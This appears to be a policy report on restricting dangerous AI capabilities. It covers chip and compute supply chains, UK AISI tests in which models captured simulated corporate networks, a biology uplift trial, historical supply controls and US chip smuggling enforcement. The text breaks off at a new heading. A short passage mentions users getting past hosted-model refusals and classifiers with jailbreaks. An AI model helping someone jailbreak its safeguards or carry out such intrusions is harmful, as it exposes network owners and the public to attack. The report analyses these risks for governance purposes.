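# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities: supply controls, enforcement gaps and the politics of limiting useful tools

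## What is being restricted and where supply can be cut

Governments and AI companies restrict certain abilities of AI systems because those abilities are useful for both ordinary work and serious crime. For example, a hospital's software team might ask an AI system to "find the flaws in this code" so it can repair them before the next update. An attacker who has obtained the same code and wants to lock the hospital out of its records could make the same request, and the same list of flaws would help both. The request doesn't show who owns the code or how the sender will use the answer.

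An ability of this kind is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The established legal definition is narrower. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank CFG, takes its definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise, under which dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. Wassenaar covers software written for weapons development but excludes software "generally available to the public", a description that fits a chatbot with millions of users. The legal definition also doesn't cover criminal uses such as extortion, so the wider sense fits the problem better.

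An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a request into an answer. During training, computers pass huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights until the answers improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Both need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, but training needs far more. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) puts the training of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of the day) at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. A single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it.

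Anyone who has a model's weights file can run the model and alter it. A hosted model's file stays on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and users reach the model over a network. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the file.

### From the chip factory to the user

The supply chain starts in a small number of factories that make virtually all high-end AI chips. Few companies supply the fast memory these chips need or the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A manufacturer can decline a sale, and the government of the country where it is based can impose export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. Counting is easiest at this stage. CFG notes that chips are physical objects that someone has to make and ship, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are effortless to share.

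Supply can also be cut at the data centre, where the owner links thousands of chips together. A developer may own the building or rent time in it from a cloud company, so a customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. The owner can refuse a customer or cut one off, and a government can require the owner to report who is renting. Most of the world's AI computing performance is in relatively few large sites, which makes these controls easier to apply. Small clusters are harder to judge. Several American universities have said that they hold 100 to 300 high-end NVIDIA chips for research, and nothing about a cluster like that shows it to be dangerous. Chips can also disappear from the record through diversion, the movement of lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them.

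The training run is the last stage at which the dangerous capability does not yet exist. A developer can decide not to start the run, and a government could prohibit runs above a set amount of compute, which is the core of the regime that Barnett describes. But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, and estimates of the reduction range from 3 times to 60 times a year. A run that needs 10,000 chips today would, two years from now, need about 1,100 chips at the slow rate and about three at the fast one, assuming it took the same length of time. Nobody currently knows whether a legal threshold would hold for several years or become useless within one.

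Training produces a file of model weights, which the developer can keep on guarded servers or publish. A government could forbid publication or set security standards against theft. The weights of the largest open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies across many chips, and a developer has no way to prove to an outsider that it has deleted them all. Once the file is public, the developer and the state can withhold only the chips needed to run it, and running it takes only a few.

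A developer keeps far more control over a model it offers as a hosted service. It can train the model to refuse requests, and it can screen requests and answers with a classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks those judged dangerous. It can also limit a capability to vetted access, for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Users can get past a model's safeguards with certain prompts, known as jailbreaks. A cloud provider can stop hosting the model, and a government with the legal power can order its withdrawal.

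The user is at the end of the chain, and a provider can refuse them an account. An attacker also needs things that other people control, such as a way into the target's network, or materials and a laboratory.

No single point in the AI supply chain allows controls that are both precise and easy to enforce. Controls early in the chain are easier to police but the least precise. A country that cannot buy chips loses hospital scheduling systems as well as attack tools. The information needed to distinguish between the two is available only near the user, where controls depend on software that people can trick and identities they can fake.

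### How dangerous current systems are

The best public measurements concern attacks on computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their launch, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimates that the whole attack would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten; the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems to which someone had already given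 it access.

That caution soon needed revising, because in May a newer version of the same model finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed better than the shorter estimate predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

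A harder test followed on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra captured the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

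Several features of the test favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do and is weak evidence of what a member of the public could get from them. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching. The network was small and had none of the cloud services on which most organisations rely, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI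 as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out a fair point for the sceptics. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against the more dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence about a model without safeguards, because GPT-5.5 was never available to the public without them. Since the launch, according to The Jakarta Post, there have also been AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, although "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a drafted email to an entire intrusion.

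The measured danger is much smaller in biology, at least with older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading chatbots (large language models, or LLMs) of the time, with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759).

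So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By the trial's own calculation, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooled across all five tasks, the results suggested that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also tended to get further before they stalled. But the trial does make a large effect unlikely. Mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

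Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. This complicates the conclusion many had drawn from the 2025 result, that laboratory work depends on a feel for the craft which text cannot convey. In one task, only 29 of the participants with AI reached the bench with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Only a new trial can show whether better advice would produce more successes, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models.

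The evidence for restricting help with network attacks is stronger than the evidence for restricting biological help. A network attack happens entirely in software, where a model can fail, retry and finish unaided for a few hundred dollars, and AISI has observed models doing this. The case for limiting biological help still depends largely on precaution, given the size of the possible harm and the trend in model capabilities.

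### Why one developer can be enough

Suppose that several developers can each build a model that is too dangerous to release, and that most of them hold it back. The restriction may fail all the same. Let n be the number of developers and p the chance that any one of them releases such a model within some period. Each holds back with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is

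1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 23% for 5 developers and 64% for 20. Cutting the number of capable developers from 20 to 5, which is roughly what chip controls attempt, would lower the chance from 64% to 23%. Keeping all 20 but making each careful enough to lower p to about 1.3%, which is the aim of rules on developers, would have the same effect.

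The assumption that developers act independently is doubtful, because they watch and copy one another. If they all made the same choice, 20 developers would be no riskier than one, and the chance of a release would stay at 5%. In a more realistic middle case, the industry is equally likely to be in a strict period, when nobody releases, or a lax one, when each developer's chance is 10%. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release among 20 developers falls from 64% to about 44%. A developer that sees its rivals abstain may instead spot an open market, which raises the risk above the formula's figure. If the others only follow whoever releases first, the chance of a first release does not change, but there is a larger number of dangerous models to deal with afterwards.

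A single release matters more when the model's weights are published, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but cannot recall published weights. Both kinds of release can cause harm across borders. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous model developed in any jurisdiction threatens all of them, so restraint must be global and open to international checking.

### Supply, enforcement and political will

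Whether supply can be restricted depends on industry and physics. The supply of new chips broadly can be, because so few factories make them, but the supply of weights already on the internet cannot. Enforcement is a separate problem that depends on inspectors, records and penalties, and on whether violators expect to be caught. A government able to restrict supply and enforce the restriction might still not act, or might act and later back down. Barnett treats this political obstacle separately from the technical ones. He expects resistance to grow as economies come to depend on AI, as the companies gain influence, and as rival states object to letting inspectors into sensitive sites.

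Public argument often confuses these questions. When someone objects that smugglers will defeat a limit on chips, the reply is that only a handful of factories exist. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because having few factories makes supply easier to cut without stopping smugglers from evading enforcement. The obstacle is different for a hosted model. Its developer could switch off a dangerous function immediately, without any inspector, but some customers use that function for honest work.

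## What supply controls did to earlier useful technologies

Governments restricted useful technologies long before AI. Four cases are documented well enough to suggest why some limits worked and others failed: encryption software, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine, the gases that damage the ozone layer, and the material for nuclear weapons.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks need it to move money, but it also lets spies and criminals hide what they are doing. From the 1950s the US government classed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption away from foreigners whose messages the National Security Agency wanted to read.

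For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export encryption software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and an attacker can try them all. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The 128-bit keys in the software these companies sold at home have 2^88 times as many possible values, too many to search this way.

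Foreign customers could get strong encryption without buying it from American companies. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales because of controls on technology that was already available abroad, and online commerce needed strong encryption both in the United States and in other countries.

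The Clinton administration tried another approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would have strongly encrypted phone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. Police could get the key with a court order. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected to the surveillance this would allow. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could block the government's access and still use the strong encryption. The administration had dropped the plan by 1996.

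Two court cases also weakened the controls, but less than people often claim. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 2000 in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to share encryption code with foreigners. Neither case reached the Supreme Court. The government had already moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996 and lifted most limits on retail and open-source software in early 2000, before the Junger ruling.

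The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, because most people use whatever their software comes with. They also left honest users less secure. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use the weak export keys of the 1990s, which their software still supported.

### Methamphetamine ingredients

The effects of drug controls are easier to measure. Methamphetamine makers in the 1990s needed ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which pharmaceutical companies put in cold and allergy tablets. These chemicals are called precursors because they become part of the finished drug. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could not watch every kitchen laboratory, so it targeted wholesalers. According to a US Department of Justice account, the DEA seized over 25 metric tons of the two chemicals from three companies between May and December 1995.

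Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked California's methamphetamine market and the drug's harms before and after the DEA shut down two precursor suppliers in mid-1995. They compared the results with figures for other drugs. A general change in policing or hospital practice should have affected cocaine and heroin too, but hospital admissions for those drugs did not change.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within eighteen.

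The policy kept many people out of hospital for those eighteen months, which has some value even if the market recovered. But it depended on an unusual target. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute its success to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and warn that the result may be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

Producers could also change their ingredients. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* reports that they switched from ephedrine to pseudoephedrine tablets once the DEA began requiring ephedrine makers to record their sales. One family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine in less than a year.

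*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug precursors and judged 14 of the controls effective. Both closures of rogue suppliers worked, as did 5 of the 10 wholesale controls, but only 7 of the 25 retail controls did. Some of those retail successes were narrow. When Mississippi required a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2010, police found far fewer laboratories, but the price of methamphetamine didn't change. Large producers had never bought their ingredients at pharmacies. One study in the review estimates that state limits on cold medicine more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, but that extra imports from Mexico then offset 62% to 83% of the effect on its price.

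The review contradicts Dobkin and Nicosia's expectation about cocaine and heroin. In 2006, the United States began regulating sodium permanganate, a chemical used to make cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the share of people reporting use in the past year fell by 32%. These effects had barely faded when the studies ended, five to eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine and heroin producers have fewer replacement chemicals and cannot move their operations as easily. That is plausible, but most of the cocaine evidence comes from one small group of researchers, and nobody has checked whether other countries that import South American cocaine saw the same disruption.

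Methamphetamine producers are still adapting to controls on precursor chemicals. According to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, a report by the UN drugs office (UNODC), worldwide seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while reported seizures of its precursors fell by 85%. Producers in some countries switched from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to a different family of chemicals, then switched back after some of the replacements came under international control.

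### Ozone-depleting gases

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and went into insulating foam. They also destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol first required cuts in production, then a phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. National governments enforce it through production limits, import licences and customs checks, and report their figures to the other parties.

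A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter. Some replacements were ready in 1987, especially for aerosols, and others were close enough that a firm deadline made them worth developing. The same companies could sell the replacements, so the Montreal Protocol threatened one of their products but not their whole business.

The treaty also penalized countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The ban extended to some products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to attract CFC factories by refusing to join would therefore lose most of its customers. But rich countries had also agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries to switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined only after that, so it is hard to tell how much the trade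 ban would have achieved without the money.

The parties have since phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040. But smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, when old cooling equipment needed them and developing countries could still legally make them. After 2012, air samples from monitoring stations showed, without factory inspections, an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

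### Nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither is easy to get. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosion, and weapons usually require about 90%. Reaching that level takes a large, specialised enrichment plant. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, so a country can have nuclear electricity without bomb material, though a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

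The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and tracks the material in them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept these inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Supplier governments also refuse to export sensitive equipment to buyers they distrust.

Five countries had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and nine have them today. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Comparing his fear with the outcome overstates the treaty's effect, because many countries had other reasons not to build the weapons, such as the cost or the protection of an ally that already had them. But the scarcity of fissile material gave governments and inspectors time to notice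 a weapons programme and put pressure on it.

Several countries found ways around the system. Israel, India and Pakistan built weapons without ever joining the treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan's programme relied on enrichment designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, although it still needed years of work and foreign parts to turn them into a plant. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member, and inspectors missed it until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had visited only the sites that Iraq declared.

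Penalties were uneven as well. North Korea faces severe sanctions, but in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which had kept its nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) adds that the IAEA's intrusive monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not accepted anything similar.

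### What a lasting control needs

A supply control is more likely to last when a few suppliers make the restricted item, enforcers can detect forbidden production, and anyone who stays outside the arrangement is worse off for it. It also helps if lawful users have a substitute and evaders do not. Refrigerator makers could accept the loss of CFCs because another gas would work, but methamphetamine producers also had a replacement, which let them escape the control.

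These conditions are only a rough guide, because they rest on four cases, each open to other explanations. AI chips, hosted models and copied weights meet them to very different degrees.

| Restricted item | Few suppliers? | Substitute for lawful users? | Substitute for evaders? | Detectable production? | Penalty for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in the 1990s | No | No | Yes, free and foreign software | No | No, foreign sellers gained |
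| Methamphetamine precursors | Yes in 1995, fewer chokepoints later | Partly, other cold remedies | Yes, other chemicals and imported drugs | Mainly at the wholesale stage | Weak |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Limited, smuggled or illegally made gas | Yes, through air samples | Yes, loss of trade |
| Nuclear material | Yes | Yes, for electricity | No | Mostly | Yes, but uneven |
| AI chips | Yes | Partly, weaker or rented chips | Partly, the same chips and better methods | Yes for factories and large sites | Yes, but it encourages rival production |
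| Hosted models | Yes at the frontier | Partly, weaker models or vetted access | Yes, another provider or an open-weight model | Use is visible to the provider | Little |
| Copied weights | No | Partly, a hosted model | Another copy is enough | No | No |

Chips come closest to the successful cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes a machine currently needed to produce the most advanced chips. They also note that such control assumes countries such as China will not develop their own production. Refusing to sell to those countries gives them a reason to try, much as the export limits on encryption left a market for foreign programmers. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, a one-sided export ban does not offer outsiders a way back into trade if they accept the same limits as everyone else.

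Chips also last longer than most of the restricted goods in these cases. A methamphetamine laboratory uses up its ephedrine and must keep finding more, so a cut in supply quickly reduces production. A smuggled chip keeps working for years, so enforcement has to stop most chips before they arrive or find them afterwards.

The provider of a hosted model can see every request and refuse service at once, which is more control than any chemical wholesaler had. But a refusal helps little if the customer can get the same capability elsewhere. One company's limit is then like one pharmacy's limit on cold medicine, which may deter amateurs but not a determined buyer, who can go to another supplier.

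Copied model weights resemble encryption software in that anyone who has the file can share it, and copying it leaves no trace that outsiders could measure. But running the largest models takes expensive chips, whereas an ordinary home computer could run PGP. Pakistan's stolen drawings are a closer comparison, because they saved years of research but the thief still needed equipment that others could withhold. Withholding chips becomes less effective as cheaper hardware becomes able to run capable models.

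### Whether powerful states accept limits on themselves

None of this shows whether a major power would restrict its own use of a technology with great military value. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical case of great powers holding back such a technology without a replacement ready. If they are right, the Montreal Protocol is a poor guide to military AI, because armies did not depend on CFCs to win wars.

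Biological weapons are the best counterexample. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. The Biological Weapons Convention then banned the whole class of weapons in 1972. Yet the American decision was easier because the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and because biological weapons threatened to give poorer states a cheap means of mass killing. The convention had no inspectors to detect violations, and the Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people at dozens of facilities. President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

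So one superpower gave up the weapons when it had a substitute and the other kept them, which fits the claim better than it refutes it. But if nuclear weapons count as a substitute for any other deterrent, the claim becomes very hard to disprove for a country that has them. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is another possible counterexample, since nothing else can shoot down an incoming missile. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the limits, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the defences of 1972 worked poorly, so neither side gave up much.

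The claim therefore holds as a warning about powerful states, based on a few cases. It applies less directly to AI while companies build the leading models. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that governments can fine a company or bind it by law in ways they cannot with another state. But the researchers expect states that see themselves falling behind the companies to try to close the gap.

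## Controlling chips and rented computing power

The United States restricts AI chips mainly through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence, who may receive them and on what conditions. It has rewritten the rules repeatedly since October 2022, often because companies had found a lawful way to get computing power that the previous version was meant to deny them. Other buyers smuggled the chips.

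### How a chip licence works

Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on how powerful it is. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles. AI models run mostly on one calculation, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention each of these multiply-accumulates counts as two operations, so the formula is

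TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is the most multiply-accumulates the chip could theoretically perform in a second, in trillions, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that many developers have used to train large models, can perform about 495 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the result is the same. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts.

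A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for restricted destinations. A chip with a TPP from 1,600 up to 4,800 can also need one if its performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the density test is meant to stop buyers from acquiring many small chips that together match a restricted one.

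BIS also considers where a chip is going, and normally refuses licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Since 2023 the policy has also covered companies from those places wherever they operate, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore faces the same refusal as its parent. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but American law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes this rule, which lets BIS control goods made entirely abroad if American designs, software or equipment went into making them.

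The seller must attach a purchase order to its licence application and state the shipment's total TPP, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally licenses no more than the quantity ordered, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. Some chips carry many more conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out what a company must do to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The seller must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places.

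Nearly all of this happens before the chip leaves the country. Afterwards, BIS depends on end-use checks, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the chips are at the declared location and being used as declared. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 export control officers making these checks overseas, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told the same hearing that more money would pay for more officers.

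Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that chip controls rely on someone being able to confirm how a chip is used after it is sold, detect diversion through third countries and keep restricted companies from renting chips they cannot buy. The controls themselves do not provide any of these abilities.

### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with the same computing power but slower connections. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and added the density test. The bureau also began to require licences for exports to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but said it would normally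 approve those applications.

Nvidia then designed a chip called the H20 for the Chinese market. Its TPP was about 2,370, low enough to avoid the limits, but it read its memory faster than an H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model, and TPP doesn't measure it. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to around 220,000 H100s, before BIS began requiring a licence for them in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20.

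In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented the rule as a worldwide framework for advanced chips and some unpublished model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

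On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A January 2026 rule implemented this by having BIS review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for requiring a licence and nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

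### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but the most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one. A total of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

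Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up cases from indictments and investigative journalism in which chips had left the lawful supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips inside China by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for buyers who didn't use a dealer. The result was about 700,000.

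The weakest part of the estimate is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25%, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. Two of the documented cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore company Megaspeed, also make up almost 90% of the 282,000. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China in the indictment. The Megaspeed figure is based on a discrepancy between two inventories, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

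Earlier estimates agree reasonably well with Epoch's but do not independently confirm it. The CNAS (2025) study, from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Its researchers had found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The newsletter ChinaTalk later based its own estimate on the CNAS figure, and Epoch also took parts of its dealer calculation from CNAS. A mistake about how much a typical dealer sells would therefore affect all three estimates.

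The evidence that chips are smuggled on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence for how many are smuggled. Peters confirmed to Congress that large-scale smuggling is happening. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

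### Gatekeeper and Megaspeed

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 financial year and brought in roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to Peters. That budget covers all its work on dual-use goods, not just chips. The chips in the Supermicro case alone were worth about 13 times BIS's annual funding. Peters wanted penalties to start at four times the value of an illegal sale, because sellers may accept a smaller fine when the profit is large.

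In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Operation Gatekeeper had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, were charged with conspiracy. Prosecutors say the network hid the real buyers and falsified export papers. They also say Yuan helped to stage inspections for American officials, which would mean that smuggling can go undetected even when officials complete an end-use check.

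Epoch's list of cases attributes 1,776 chips to Hao Global, about 0.3% of its median estimate of the total. The announcement came on the day that Trump opened lawful sales of the H200, one of the two chips in the case. The prosecution still had a purpose, since licences impose conditions on buyers that smuggling evades. But the government was now willing to allow sales of a chip whose illegal export had justified prison sentences on national security grounds.

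The Megaspeed case is much larger and remains unresolved. The company rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Those imports contained at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves some 50,000 without a known location.

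The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. According to MeriTalk, it asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's authorities in June, when Nvidia also put the company on its own no-sell list. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. BIS added Megaspeed and six connected companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Suppliers need a licence to sell American-controlled goods to listed companies, and BIS normally refuses to grant one.

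Megaspeed says it obeys US export law, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba says the listing of its Singapore subsidiary, one of the six, is a mistake (bdnews24, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed*, 2026). The department had not added any company to the list since October 2025. In July, Shepardson and Freifeld reported Representative Gregory Meeks's complaint that Chinese companies had not gone so long without a new listing in more than a decade.

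Commentators disagree about what the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former export control official at the National Security Council, noticed that BIS had left out a legal designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to chips made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. That seems right, and it would limit the gap to weaker chips.

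### Lawful sales to Chinese companies

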